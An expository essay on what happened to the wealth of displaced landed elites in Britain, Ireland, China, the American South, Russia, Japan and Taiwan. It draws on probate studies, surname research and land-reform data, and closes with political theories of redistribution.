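In 1921 the *Estates Gazette*, a trade journal, announced that a quarter of the land in England and Wales had changed hands in four years. F. M. L. Thompson, the leading historian of landowners, adopted the estimate in his 1963 book. The sales became famous as the largest transfer of land since Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, and Nairn, in *Landed England*, cites them as the moment when the old order collapsed. According to *England Changing Hands* (2016), the estimate would mean sales of 6 to 8 million acres. That is about a quarter of the farmland in England and Wales, but only around a fifth of their total area.

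In 2007 the historians John Beckett and Michael Turner traced the estimate to the trade journal and doubted that so much land had changed hands. A figure from the time gives their doubts some support. According to a statement of December 1924 in *The Tenure of Agricultural Land* (1925), farmers who owned their land had doubled their share of the farmed area in five years to about 25 percent, a gain of about 12.5 percent of the total, or a little over 3 million acres. Other landlords and speculators also bought land, and some farms sold more than once, so total sales could have been well above this. But if the statement is right, landlords as a group gave up closer to an eighth of the farmland than a quarter.

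Many landlords had good financial reasons to sell. Land prices had risen during the First World War, while landlords had been slow to raise rents. Thompson put the return on land at about 3 percent, when securities paid 7 or 8. An owner who sold land yielding £1,000 a year would have got about £33,000, which would have earned £2,300 a year at 7 percent. In 1921 the government ended its wartime support for grain prices, and many farmers who had borrowed to buy their land were soon in financial trouble.

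Thompson later called the sales a "self-liquidation" that made landowners harder for reformers to target. This is more convincing than the idea that landowners simply collapsed. An owner with a large mortgage might have had little choice, but the sales also let many families leave farming at close to the best time.

### The buyout in Ireland

Irish landlords faced much stronger opposition. During the Land War of 1879 to 1882, tenants withheld rent and boycotted landlords, agents and anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. Parliament responded in 1881 by letting a land commission fix rents. The commission cut rents by about a fifth on average, and by about another fifth when it reviewed them 15 years later, so a rent of £156 in 1880 could be £100 by 1903.

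From 1885 the state lent tenants the whole price of their farms, but many landlords would not sell at what tenants could afford. An act of 1903, named after George Wyndham, the minister for Ireland, closed the gap. The state paid the landlord in cash, and the tenant repaid 3.25 percent of the price every year for 68½ years. Suppose a tenant who owed £100 in rent agreed to pay £80 a year instead. The price was

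80 ÷ 0.0325 = £2,462,

or 24.6 years' purchase. The Treasury added a bonus of 12 percent, or £295, which the tenant did not have to repay. If the landlord invested the total of £2,757 at 3.5 percent, he received about £96 a year and no longer had to collect rent from anyone. The tenant paid a fifth less than before and would eventually own the farm.

Landlord and tenant could both gain because the state borrowed at 2.75 percent, which was less than the return a private buyer of Irish land would have wanted. Taxpayers provided the bonus and took on the risk that tenants would stop paying. Many real prices were lower than in this example, and landlords also had to pay off their mortgages. The landlord in the example kept 96 percent of his 1903 rent, but because of earlier rent cuts, this was only 62 percent of his 1880 rent. Still, few displaced elites in other countries did as well.

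Irish landlords who waited to sell usually got less. In 1923 the Irish Free State made the remaining sales compulsory and paid in bonds, on less generous terms. Republicans had also burned more than 200 country houses since 1920. In 1932 the Free State stopped passing the tenants' payments to London, but the British Treasury kept paying the investors who had financed the earlier purchases. The dispute did not affect landlords who had sold for cash.

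### Coal, towns and company boards

Many British landowners profited from industry, although Beren's comparison, in which the aristocracy dwindled as industry grew up around it, could suggest that they missed out on it. In Britain a landowner generally owned the coal under his fields and could lease it to a mining company for a payment on every ton. Reformers claimed that family settlements stopped owners from developing their land. Daunton (2020) reports in *Michael Thompson* that Thompson's research on the dukes of Northumberland showed that a settled estate could mine coal successfully. The marquesses of Bute went further and built docks at Cardiff to export coal from South Wales.

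Owners near growing towns did even better. The Grosvenors, later dukes of Westminster, leased fields on the edge of London to builders, usually for up to 99 years. The builder paid a modest ground rent and put up houses at his own expense. When the lease ended, the Grosvenors owned the houses as well as the land and could let them at full rent. Railway companies also paid generously for the land they crossed, and a station could make the surrounding fields much more valuable.

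By 1896, 167 peers, over a quarter of the peerage, were company directors. Some knew the business, while others lent their names to impress investors. Marriage brought in money too. Naked Capitalism's *The Downton Abbey Effect* (2021) describes research showing that when farm prices fell, aristocrats married fewer daughters of British landowners and more American heiresses. The growing number of rich Americans could explain part of this trend, but marriages to other foreign women also increased. In 1895 the ninth Duke of Marlborough, whose estate was deep in debt, married Consuelo Vanderbilt and received $2.5 million in railway stock.

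The aristocrats who gained least owned grain land, had large debts and had no coal or town nearby. Many landowners were in this position, especially squires. Even the successful ones mostly owned the land that industry used, not the businesses. They took a few pence on each ton of coal, while shareholders in steelworks, shipyards and banks could reinvest their profits and expand. Farmland fell from roughly half of Britain's private wealth in the eighteenth century to less than a tenth by 1914, so a family that kept all its fields still needed other income to keep its place among the rich.

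Parliament later also bought out some of this income. In 1938 it nationalised coal and paid the owners £66.45 million for royalties of £4.43 million a year, or 15 years' worth. Invested at 3.5 percent, this would have replaced just over half of the income, although the royalties would have ended eventually as the coal ran out. A 1967 law let many leaseholders buy their houses from the ground landlord. The Duke of Westminster's trustees said they had lost about £2.5 million on 80 such sales and took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them in 1986.

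### Did the families grow poorer?

When someone dies in England or Wales, a public probate record usually states the value of the estate. Bond and Morton (2021), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth 1858-2018*, used these records to track the wealth of hereditary peers. They found values for 3,074 of the 4,014 who died in that period.

The average peer left more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. The families therefore grew poorer in absolute terms, but mostly in the middle of the twentieth century, and many recovered afterwards. A later paper from the same project, *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023), finds that the median peer was a millionaire in today's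 money throughout.

The 2023 paper finds that only the wealthiest peers shared in the recovery, so a typical title-holder is probably still poorer than his predecessor of 1910. The highest yearly average, £70.5 million, came in 2016, when the sixth Duke of Westminster died and left about £616 million. The study has only 19 peers in an average year, and in a group of that size his estate alone would add £32 million to the average.

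Relative to the rest of the country, the fall was much larger. British output per person is about five times what it was before the First World War. An estate that is worth three-quarters as much as in 1910 is therefore only about

0.75 ÷ 5 = 0.15,

or 15 percent, as large compared with the average income. Most of this change is dilution.

Probate records are less helpful for measuring the effect of the agricultural depression. Bond and Morton found that the estates peers left did not shrink during the depression or follow the price of farmland, and concluded that peers had already put much of their money elsewhere. Rothery (2007), in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870-1935*, reached a similar conclusion about untitled landowners in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire, whose personal wealth held up because they moved into safer investments. But both studies leave out land held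 under family settlements, which made up most aristocratic land. A peer's settled land could have lost half its value without directly changing the figure in his probate record. The results are good evidence that peers had other money, but they cannot show that the depression left their total wealth intact.

The studies also give different dates for the start of the decline. The 2021 article puts it at the Second World War. The 2023 paper finds a turning point in 1922 if it groups peers by the year they inherited, and in 1935 if it groups them by the year they died. These dates are more consistent than they seem, since a man who inherited in 1922 might not die until 1950. Peerages given to rich businessmen also kept the average up between the wars and hid the losses of older families.

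Peers who inherited from 1920 on left about £10 million less, on average, than those who had inherited earlier. The doubling of the top rate of death duty in 1920 could explain some of this drop, but the same men also lived through the Depression, another world war and high income taxes. In an analysis that accounts for the falling share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent of Britons, the death duty rate in the year a peer inherited has no measurable effect. The peers seem to have lost money mainly because large British fortunes in general shrank over the century.

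Some of the recorded decline reflects wealth that families hid from the tax authorities. The economic historian Neil Cummins compared what elite dynasties declared before and after 1920 and concluded that some had concealed at least 35 percent of their inheritance, according to LSE's *English dynasties hiding 35 per cent of inherited wealth* (2022). If every peer after 1945 had hidden 35 percent, the true average would have been £7.7 million instead of the recorded £5 million, which would still be a fall of more than 60 percent.

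### Land, seats and taxes today

According to Spear's, a magazine about private wealth, 482 peers owned about 16 million acres in 1883. This was around a fifth of the United Kingdom, which then included all of Ireland. Of the 29 richest landed peerages of that time, 22 still have their titles and significant estates. Together they own about a million acres, and the magazine values them at £16 billion.

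The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry own about 30 percent of England. The figure is rough, because the land register was incomplete and "gentry" has no exact definition. If it is close, the landed families own much less than in Bateman's time, when peers, large landowners and squires had more than half of England and Wales, but their share of the land is still far larger than their share of the population. Many families sold the outer farms and kept the centre of the estate. Beckett found that in 1980 about half of the large landowners still held all or much of the core estate their families had owned a century earlier. Others gave up their estates entirely, and owners demolished more than a thousand country houses during the twentieth century.

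The aristocracy's political decline was more complete, although landowners learned to work as a pressure group and the Country Landowners Association, founded in 1907, became influential in farm policy. In 1999 a Labour government removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the House of Lords. When one of the remaining peers died, a by-election among people with hereditary titles filled the seat. *How the aristocracy preserved their power* (Bryant, 2017) gives the example of Lord Lyell, who inherited a 10,000-acre estate at the age of four and sat in the Lords for nearly 47 years. A law passed in 2026 ended hereditary peers' right to sit in the Lords.

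Landowners also lost part of a valuable tax exemption in 2026. Since 1992 most farmland had passed to heirs free of inheritance tax. From April 2026 the full exemption covers only the first £2.5 million of farm and business property, and heirs pay an effective 20 percent on the rest. The government had first planned a limit of £1 million but raised it after farmers protested. On farmland worth £50 million, the tax is

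(50 − 2.5) × 0.2 = £9.5 million,

which the heirs can pay over ten years without interest. If the land earns 2 percent a year in rent, these instalments take £950,000 of the £1 million that comes in each year. The owner can still avoid the tax by giving the land to his heir and living for another seven years.

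## What elite families passed on after losing their property

British peers in decline usually still had estates to leave to their heirs. Chinese landlords and Russian nobles had almost nothing to leave, and American slaveholders had much less than before. Researchers have found that the descendants of families that lost property still tended to recover, and some were ahead of their neighbours two generations later. They seem to have inherited human capital, meaning the knowledge, skills and habits that make a person's work worth more, and to have had relatives who could help them.

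### The grandchildren of China's landlords

In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), the economists Alesina, Seror, Yang and colleagues asked whether land reform and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, which disrupted schooling, had ended the advantages of China's old elite. They used household surveys that recorded families' class labels to compare the grandchildren of the elite, defined as landlords and rich peasants, with people from other families.

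The elite's grandchildren earned 16 percent more than people from other families and had 11 percent more years of schooling. Their parents had no comparable lead, so the revolutions had reduced the elite's advantage for a time. If people from other families had eight years of schooling, the grandchildren had about 0.9 of a year more. Economists often estimate that an extra year of schooling raises earnings by 8 to 10 percent, so schooling could account for roughly half of the income gap.

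Landlords did bury silver, and grandchildren might have dug it up, so hidden wealth could explain some of the rest, although the middle generation should have gained from it first. The elite's grandchildren also had different attitudes. They minded inequality less, were keener on markets and education, and were more likely to think that hard work leads to success. The economists also found that contact between the generations mattered. A child needs contact with older relatives to learn their attitudes but could inherit silver without it.

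This evidence makes hidden wealth less likely but does not rule it out. A family with hidden silver could hardly have spent it under Mao, but might have used it to open a business in the 1980s. Owning a business could also make people more favorable to markets. Another problem is that landlords' sons often had trouble finding wives because of their class labels. Those who married may have been unusually capable, and only they had children who could appear in a survey. Treiman and Walder's 1996 survey had already found higher household incomes among people with bad labels, so the income gap itself is fairly secure.

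### Slaveholders' sons after the American Civil War

Emancipation cost white Southerners a huge amount of wealth, because the law had treated about 4 million enslaved people as property. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbade compensation to their former owners. Most owners kept their land, so families that had been equally rich before the war could have very different fortunes after it, depending on how much of their wealth had been in land rather than in enslaved people.

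*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) used census records to compare white Southern households that had equal wealth in 1860 but held different amounts of it in slaves. For example, if land had kept its price, a family with $15,000 in slaves and $5,000 in land would have had $5,000 left after the war, while a family with $5,000 in slaves and $15,000 in land would have had $15,000. The households that had owned more slaves were substantially poorer by 1870. Their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the other households by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

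The comparison is a good one because the two groups had been equally rich and lived in the same region. The families that kept more wealth had a large head start in 1870, but it gave their sons and grandsons no lasting lead. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler, 2026) mentions similar evidence from lottery wins, which seem to have only modest effects on how the winners' children do.

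The census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so the economists had to judge later generations by substitutes such as occupation and, in 1940, schooling. A grandson who had caught up with his peers on these measures could still have owned far less than his grandfather had in 1860.

Ager and colleagues became more cautious over time in explaining how former slaveholding families recovered. In one working paper, they reported that sons had recovered by 1880, partly by taking white-collar jobs and marrying into higher-status families. In another, they found that marrying into other former slaveholding families had helped sons recover, and that grandsons had overtaken their peers. In the published article, they report only that grandsons caught up with their peers, and that marriage networks and elite connections "may have aided in recovery". Entrepreneurship and other skills seemed less important.

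Connections can bring wealth as well as work. A young man who married a landowner's daughter might get a job from her father, or a farm. The Southern families also recovered in a society that favoured them. White Southerners regained control of the state governments by 1877, and they later took the vote from most Black men and kept Black children in worse schools. Chinese landlords' children, by contrast, had to recover under a government that discriminated against them.

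### Russia's educated estates

Russia's government also discriminated against the old elite, but it needed educated people. Before 1917 every Russian belonged to a legal estate, such as the nobility, the clergy, the merchants or the peasantry. The largest urban estate was the *meshchane*, mostly small traders, craftsmen and clerks. Lankina argues in *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia* (2022) that the estate system shaped Russian society long after the revolution abolished it.

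In her account, the estate system gave townspeople reasons to invest in education. After 1917 they could no longer own a business or collect rent, but the new state was short of teachers, doctors and engineers. Members of the educated estates took many of these jobs and prepared their children for similar ones. Their descendants became the core of the Soviet professional class.

In *The Two-Pronged Middle Class*, Lankina and Libman distinguish the pre-revolutionary middle class from the one that the Soviet state created quickly as it industrialised. They combined district data on the old legal estates with surveys and archives. Districts where more *meshchane* (members of an urban estate) had lived before the revolution had more competitive elections and freer media after communism.

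This is weaker evidence about families than the Chinese study provides. The statistics compare places and measure political outcomes rather than income, so there is no figure comparable to the 16 percent. A town with many traders in 1897 probably also had good schools and a railway station, which could have kept it ahead even if every trader's family had left. Lankina uses archives and family histories to trace the connection between generations, but families who prospered are more likely to have left papers and memoirs.

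Most *meshchane* had also never been rich, so the case is better evidence of how an educated middle class survived than of how a displaced elite did. It suggests that for nobles who stayed in Russia after 1917, a medical degree was more useful than an estate.

Many Hungarian noble families ended their surnames with a *y* where commoners used an *i*. *Social Mobility and Political Regimes*, co-written by the economic historian Gregory Clark, tracked these surnames from 1949 to 2017. The status of people who had them moved towards the average at about the same slow rate under communism and capitalism. Persistence was 0.80 among inventors and 0.71 among people in *Who is Who* books, on a scale where 0 means a group's advantage disappears in one generation and 1 means it never shrinks.

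### How rare surnames reveal ancestry

Clark has used the same method in many other countries. He takes a rare surname that once belonged mainly to an elite and divides its share of a later elite, such as doctors, by its share of the population. If 1 in 10,000 people has the surname but 4 in 10,000 doctors do, its relative representation is 4. He then estimates how fast this number falls towards 1.

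To calculate the rate of decline, Clark assumes that status follows a bell curve. If a group's share of the top 1 percent is four times its share of the population, its average status is about 0.58 standard deviations above the population's. If persistence is 0.8, its children average 0.46, its grandchildren 0.37, and so on. The table shows the group's relative representation in the top 1 percent at two rates of persistence, assuming status varies as much within the group as outside it.

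| Generation | Persistence of 0.4 | Persistence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original elite | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Children | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Grandchildren | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Great-grandchildren | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Studies that compare parents' and children's incomes or occupations typically find a persistence rate of 0.4, while Clark and his colleagues usually find 0.7 to 0.8. Clark argues in *The Son Also Rises* (2014) that rates are similar in countries as different as the modern United States, Communist China and Japan.

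For China, Clark's team used rare surnames that had been prominent in the Qing dynasty elite. According to Quadrant's review of the book, *The Son Also Rises* (2014), the persistence of these surnames from 1912 to 2008 was 0.9 among professors, 0.8 among company board chairs and 0.74 among central government officials. The reviewer concluded that neither mass murder nor rapid growth had much effect on this persistence. But the surname data cover only people who stayed and had descendants, so they would miss any family that the revolution wiped out.

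In Japan, rare samurai surnames are still more common among high-status groups than in the general population. Most commoners registered surnames only in the 1870s, so an older rare name is a fairly good sign of a samurai family. It is a less reliable sign of biological descent, because Japanese families without a suitable son often adopted a capable young man who took their name. A family could therefore keep its high status partly by adopting talented men.

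*Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan* (2025) follows named fathers and sons, including adopted sons, through successive editions of a directory of prominent people instead of relying on surname averages. Sons of men in the fourth edition made up 3.6 percent of everyone in the twelfth, far more than their share of the population. The figures confirm that status ran in families, but they do not separate the samurai from the rest of the elite.

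### Why group averages can mislead

The main criticism of the surname method is that a group's average can persist even if individual families rise and fall quickly. Suppose everyone called Ashby lives in a rich city where the average income is 60, and everyone called Birch lives in a poor region where it is 40. Within each place, sons' incomes are unrelated to their fathers'. The surname averages will stay at 60 and 40, so the method would give a persistence of 1, even though an Ashby who earns 90 can expect his son to earn 60, like any other Ashby.

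Del Pizzo and colleagues measured how much estimates of persistence depend on the method, using American men aged 30 to 40 in the 1940 census and their fathers in the 1920 census. They scored each man's occupation by its typical income. Persistence was 0.39 when they compared sons with their own fathers, and 0.59 when they replaced the father's score with the average for everyone who shared his surname. When they calculated the surname averages from a separate 5 percent sample, which left out most of the fathers, the estimate for the same sons fell to 0.29.

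The figure rises to 0.59 partly because averaging cancels out luck and bad data. But people who share a surname are often distant relatives, and distant relatives resemble each other mainly in traits that families pass on very reliably. If parents pass on a trait at a rate of 0.2, the resemblance falls below 0.01 after three generations, compared with about twenty generations at a rate of 0.8. Surname averages therefore give extra weight to slow-changing characteristics, which in the American data included race and region. Del Pizzo and colleagues consider surnames useful for studying how long group differences last but less suitable for measuring how closely children resemble their parents.

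Clark has since answered the criticism by comparing individual relatives instead of surname averages. In *The inheritance of social status*, Clark (2023) used family trees covering 422,374 people in England between 1600 and 2022 to compare relatives as distant as fourth cousins on measures such as occupation, education and house value. Across the measures, he estimated that the resemblance fell to 0.79 of its previous level with each step in the family tree. This is very close to his surname results.

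The reply shows that status persisted across distant relatives, but it is less certain that the rate was constant. Each further degree of cousin adds two steps, so at a constant rate of 0.79 per step, the resemblance should fall to 0.62 (0.79 × 0.79) of its previous level. For house values, it fell to 0.67 of its previous level between first and second cousins, 0.71 between second and third, and 0.78 between third and fourth. The decline slowed, as Del Pizzo and colleagues would expect if families pass on several things at different rates. For the occupations of men born from 1780 to 1859, the corresponding ratios were 0.62, 0.52 and 0.51, so the decline sped up. The estimates for third and fourth cousins are rough, and neither pattern establishes whether the rate was constant.

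Even on Clark's figures, a parent's position only moderately predicts a child's. The correlation between parents' and children's house values was 0.36. His higher figure of 0.79 is for underlying family status, which any single measure captures poorly.

Clark thinks the pattern looks like genetic inheritance combined with a strong tendency to marry people of similar status, though he accepts that his data cannot prove it. He found that sons whose fathers had died early resembled their fathers almost as much as other sons did. This is somewhat at odds with the finding by Alesina and colleagues that contact mattered in China, but a fatherless boy still had a mother and perhaps an uncle who could pay for school. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* objects that Clark's model leaves out cultural inheritance, so the effects of culture appear to be genetic. The economist Corak (2014), in *Social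 mobility, fixed forever*, had already criticized Clark's book for overreach.

### What it means for a class to survive

Whether descendants inherited ability, good habits or family connections, they generally had to work to benefit. A landlord could collect rent without working. His granddaughter might earn a good salary as an engineer, but only if she did the job and someone needed an engineer. A government can take land and leave its former owner with nothing, but it cannot use an engineer's knowledge without her.

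Human capital was not necessarily a better inheritance than property. In England, where families could pass on both, Clark found that wealth persisted more strongly than other kinds of status, at 0.84 to 0.86 per generation. He excluded wealth from his main results because parents can give it directly to their children. Human capital mattered so much in China and Russia because governments had stopped families from passing on anything else.

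The value of an inherited education also depended on demand for it. In *People versus Places*, Shiue and Keller (2025) found that elite families in China kept their status after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, while the regions that had suffered the most destruction stayed behind. Families more exposed to the destruction passed on a stronger commitment to the civil service examinations. This made sense because the new Qing dynasty still recruited officials by examination, but the training lost much of its value when the dynasty abolished the examinations in 1905. The bannermen had few skills that anyone wanted after 1912, whereas many samurai could read, teach and keep accounts.

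The recovery of the Chinese families looks smaller beside what they had lost. Suppose a landlord had five times the average income before the revolution, and his grandson has 1.16 times the average. The family's lead has shrunk from 400 percent to 16 percent, so it has kept only

0.16 ÷ 4 = 0.04,

or 4 percent of its old lead. The grandson is better off than most of his neighbours, and in that sense the family has survived. But the recovery came too late for the landlord and mostly too late for his children.

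By 1953 the landlords no longer existed as a class living on rent. Their grandchildren's incomes are evidence that the families had useful things to teach and that employers would pay for them, but not that anyone respected the old claims to land.

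## Conditions that predict whether a displaced elite kept its wealth

The table lists the main cases by date. The fifth column compares what each class had before its losses began with what it had about 30 years later. A question mark marks entries based on thin evidence or inference. Some entries measure income and others land, so they allow only a rough ranking.

| Class | What it lost | Kind of claim | Compensation | Share kept after about 30 years | Political fate |
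|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French nobles, 1789–93 | Dues, offices, émigrés' land | Mixed | None for dues; bonds for land in 1825 | Two-thirds of income ? | Back in power 1815–30 |
| Cherokee, 1838 | Eastern homeland | Treaty | About 70 cents an acre | Almost none of the homeland | Forced removal |
| Russian nobles, 1861 | Serfs, part of their land | Land and labour | State securities | More than half ? | Still ran the countryside |
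| Ordinary samurai, 1868–76 | Stipends | State payment | Bonds | Under a tenth ? | Many became officials |
| Japan's great lords, 1868–76 | Domains, stipends | State payment | Bonds | A quarter to a third of income ? | Seats in the upper house |
| British landowners, 1870s on | No estates by force | Land | None needed | Most ? | Lost their veto in 1911 |
| Lakota, 1877 | Black Hills | Treaty | None until 1980, then refused | None of the hills | Federal control |
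| Irish landlords, 1881–1903 | Leased farms | Land | Cash and a bonus | 60 percent of income ? | Lost local power |
| Qing emperor and bannermen, 1912–24 | Allowance, stipends | State payment | None | None of the payments | Emperor expelled |
| Russian nobles, 1917–18 | Land, bonds, shares | All kinds | None | Almost nothing in Russia | Lost status; many fled |
| German princes, 1918–26 | Thrones, some estates | Land and houses | Settlements | Much in the west, little in the east ? | No office |
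| Chinese landlords, 1946–53 | Fields, tools, animals | Land | None | Almost nothing | Class enemies until 1979 |
| Japanese landlords, 1947–49 | Most leased fields | Land | Bonds ruined by inflation | Little beyond exempt property ? | Ordinary voters |
| Indian princes, 1947–71 | States, then purses | Constitutional guarantee | Purses for about 22 years | Palaces and other property, reduced ? | Many won elections |
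| Taiwanese landlords, 1953 | Leased fields above a limit | Land | Rice bonds and shares | Unknown; paid about a third of value ? | Influence in the province |

The samurai entry, about 8 percent, is the share of income left after the bond exchange (42 percent) multiplied by the share of bonds that samurai still held about six years later (18 percent). It excludes whatever they got for the bonds they sold.

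### Votes, weapons and promises

Displaced elites that could still block laws kept the most wealth. British and Irish landlords had the House of Lords' veto until 1911, and Germany's referendum rules in effect counted abstentions as votes for the princes. Russia's nobles had no legal veto in 1861, but the tsar relied on them to run the countryside. Prussia's lords also stayed close to power when they gave up their feudal rights between 1807 and 1821. Nakamura reports that peasants there had to hand over a third of their land if they held it by hereditary right and half if they held it for one lifetime. French nobles are an exception, because they could block nothing in 1793 but most still kept their land, since the state took it mainly from people who had fled.

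The ability to fight was a less reliable predictor of whether a class kept its wealth. Satsuma had one of the strongest armies in Japan, and most of its samurai kept their full income in 1876. But the Lakota won a treaty by fighting and still lost the Black Hills within nine years, and the Chinese landlords' local influence was one of the Communist Party's reasons for attacking them. A class that can cause trouble gives a government reason to either pay it or crush it, and the government will probably choose to crush it once it expects to win.

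Bargaining power is also temporary, and India's princes lost theirs once they had signed their accession agreements. Indian courts delayed the princes' losses by a year, and US courts offered the Lakota money a century after the government took their land. Foreign armies had larger effects, sometimes helping the old owners and sometimes hurting them. They restored the French king whose brother later compensated the émigrés, and they took the Hohenzollerns' estates in eastern Germany.

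### What the new government needed

Japan replaced the samurai's stipends, which took about a third of its revenue, with bonds that it honoured, while India cancelled its princes' purses even though they cost it almost nothing. A large claim forces a government to act, but it often has many holders, who could be dangerous if they got nothing. India could cancel the purses without making many enemies.

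A government's need for followers predicts confiscation better than its need for money. The French assembly needed peasant soldiers in 1792, the Bolsheviks and the Chinese Communists needed peasant support in civil wars, and American politicians wanted settlers' votes. Sometimes a government needs the old class itself as followers. Nakamura points out that Japan, after ending its own lords' rights, built up landlords in colonial Taiwan and Korea to support its rule.

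Personal ties to the new rulers protected individuals better than they protected whole classes. Former samurai ran the Japanese government that cut samurai incomes by more than half, but they also gave many samurai public jobs.

Displaced elites generally kept land and houses longer than they kept payments from a treasury, as happened with the German and Indian princes. Slow change also gave owners time to convert one kind of property into another. British landowners protected themselves against falling rents by moving money from farms into securities. Russian nobles also moved money into securities, but this didn't protect them once the Bolsheviks cancelled those too.

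### Landlords in Japan and Taiwan

Between 1946 and 1953, while the Communists were taking landlords' fields on the Chinese mainland, Japan and Taiwan transferred most leased farmland to tenants and promised to pay the landlords for it. According to *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025), American officials backed both reforms to weaken communism's appeal to poor farmers, and one adviser, Wolf Ladejinsky, worked on both. The two governments set similar prices for the land, but landlords in Japan fared very differently from those in Taiwan.

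In most of Japan, landlords who lived in the village could keep one hectare of leased land, and absentee landlords had to sell all of theirs. The government fixed the price in the autumn of 1945 and never adjusted it for inflation. Ouchi, in *The Japanese Land Reform*, gives figures that show the effect. An average paddy field of 10 ares (a quarter of an acre) produced 300 kilograms of rice a year. That was worth 300 yen in 1945 and about 12,400 yen in 1950, when the official price of the field came to only 5 percent of a year's crop:

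0.05 × 12,400 = 620 yen.

In 1945, 620 yen would have bought about two years' crop, but by 1950 it bought less than three weeks' worth. Chiang and colleagues describe the price as 40 times the nominal rent of 1945. That rent must have been an official figure far below what tenants paid, because tenants gave up half the crop or more, and 40 times that would be at least 20 years' crop rather than two.

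Some landlords ended up destitute after Japan's postwar land reform. Those who owned forest, which the reform left alone, or had invested outside farming were safer. Many educated landlords and their children found professional work or posts in village offices and co-operatives. Landlords sued, but Japan's Supreme Court upheld the reform in 1956. Thirty years after the reform, the bonds they had received for their land were worth a few cartons of cigarettes per acre, according to *Debating the Allied Occupation of Japan, Part Two*.

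In Taiwan, the Nationalist government (KMT) first capped rents at 37.5 percent of the crop and then sold public land, according to Taiwan Review's *Steps in the Implementation of Land Reform in Taiwan* (1953). In 1953 it bought all land that landlords held above a set limit, which Taiwan Today reports was three hectares of medium-grade paddy or six of dry land. The state paid 2.5 times the land's annual main crop, 70 percent of it in bonds and 30 percent in shares of state companies. It repaid the bonds in rice or sweet potatoes over ten years, with 4 percent interest, so inflation could not destroy their value.

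A landlord whose land produced 100 tonnes of rice a year received 37.5 tonnes in rent after the cap. The price for the land was 250 tonnes, or 6.7 times his annual rent. If he could have invested the whole sum at 4 percent, he would have received 10 tonnes a year, or 27 percent of his rent. But he was paid in bonds and shares that he could not easily sell, and Chiang and colleagues argue that the government overvalued both. Banks were charging about 12 percent after inflation. Discounted at that rate, a ten-year bond repaid in equal instalments with 4 percent interest is worth about 70 percent of its face value.

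Chiang and colleagues estimate that the price was 32 percent of the land's market value. In 1927 paddy land had cost 6.6 times its annual output, and yields in one county had since risen by 19 percent, so they calculate

2.5 ÷ 6.6 ÷ 1.19 = 0.32.

This figure is rough because it relies on a price ratio from 26 years earlier. The rent cap had probably also lowered land prices by 1953, in which case the estimate includes what landlords lost from the cap as well as from the sale.

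Taiwan's landlords did far better than Japan's, although their government had fewer reasons to spare them. Chiang and colleagues argue that the KMT met little resistance because it had no ties to local landowners. The KMT had also killed perhaps 10,000 civilians when it put down an uprising in 1947.

Liao and Chu (2015), in *A Middle-of-the-Road Land Reform*, dispute the idea that Taiwan's landlords were too weak to resist land reform. In December 1949 Taiwanese politicians, many of them from landowning families, objected to two appointments in the provincial government, and the provincial assembly suspended its session. The KMT's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, gave way within weeks because he feared an invasion from the mainland and badly needed American support. The politicians' preferred candidate for one of the posts later tried to obstruct the land bill. A cabinet member spoke for the landlords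 and won concessions, and provincial officials greatly widened the exemption for leased farmland in towns.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The KMT's lack of ties helps explain why it was willing to take the landlords' land, and its weakness helps explain why it compensated them. It took most of the land, since the tenanted share of farmland fell from 41 to 10 percent. Officials had also learned from Japan, whose cash bonds had made its reform look "almost like confiscation", according to Taiwan Review, a government magazine.

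### Three theories and the cases they miss

The political scientist Michael Albertus found that autocrats had redistributed more wealth than democracies. His evidence in *Political regimes and redistribution* was data on land reform and on seizures of banks and natural resources, mostly in Latin America. Poor voters outnumber rich ones in democracies, but elected governments face courts, second chambers and other obstacles that landowners can use to block redistribution. An autocrat faces fewer obstacles, and he has a motive to redistribute if the people who keep him in power are at odds with a rich elite outside the government.

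Albertus's theory fits Taiwan and mainland China well. It also fits occupied Japan, where the American commander did not answer to Japanese voters. India is less of a problem than it seems, because Albertus allows that an elected government with a large enough majority can also redistribute. The Meiji government is a harder case, because it took income from the class its leaders and many of its supporters came from. The theory also fails to explain the removal of the Cherokee, which an elected Congress approved. The Cherokee had no vote, so a theory about rich and poor citizens hardly applies to them.

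Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that a ruling elite blocks economic change when the change threatens its power. If the elite expects to stay in power, they argue, it can accept losing income because it can then tax whoever gets rich.

Their model compares the two choices. Suppose ruling landowners earn 10 from the old economy, could raise 20 by taxing a new industry, and get another 100 from being in power. If they have a 90 percent chance of keeping power whatever they do, blocking the industry saves their 10 but costs them 0.9 × 20 = 18 in expected tax, so they let it grow. If the industry would cut their chance of keeping power to 60 percent, blocking it gains them

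(0.9 − 0.6) × 100 + 10 − 0.6 × 20 = 28,

and they will do it if it costs less than 28.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that British and German landowners felt secure and let industry grow, while Russian and Austrian elites feared that industry would bring revolution. They use this to explain differences in railway building. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany had 5,856, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and Russia only 501. They call the explanation speculative, and Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which may account for some of the gap.

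The theory explains what elites try to do better than it explains what they keep. British landowners still lost their veto in 1911. Chinese landlords and Native nations never controlled a government that could have blocked the changes that ruined them. Meiji Japan fits the theory if the elite means the few men in office, who kept their positions, but not if it means the samurai. One part of the theory does apply to most of the cases. Elites resist change partly because they fear losing out, and nobody can make a binding promise to compensate them afterwards. That fear is reasonable, since India's government abolished the payments it had promised the princes.

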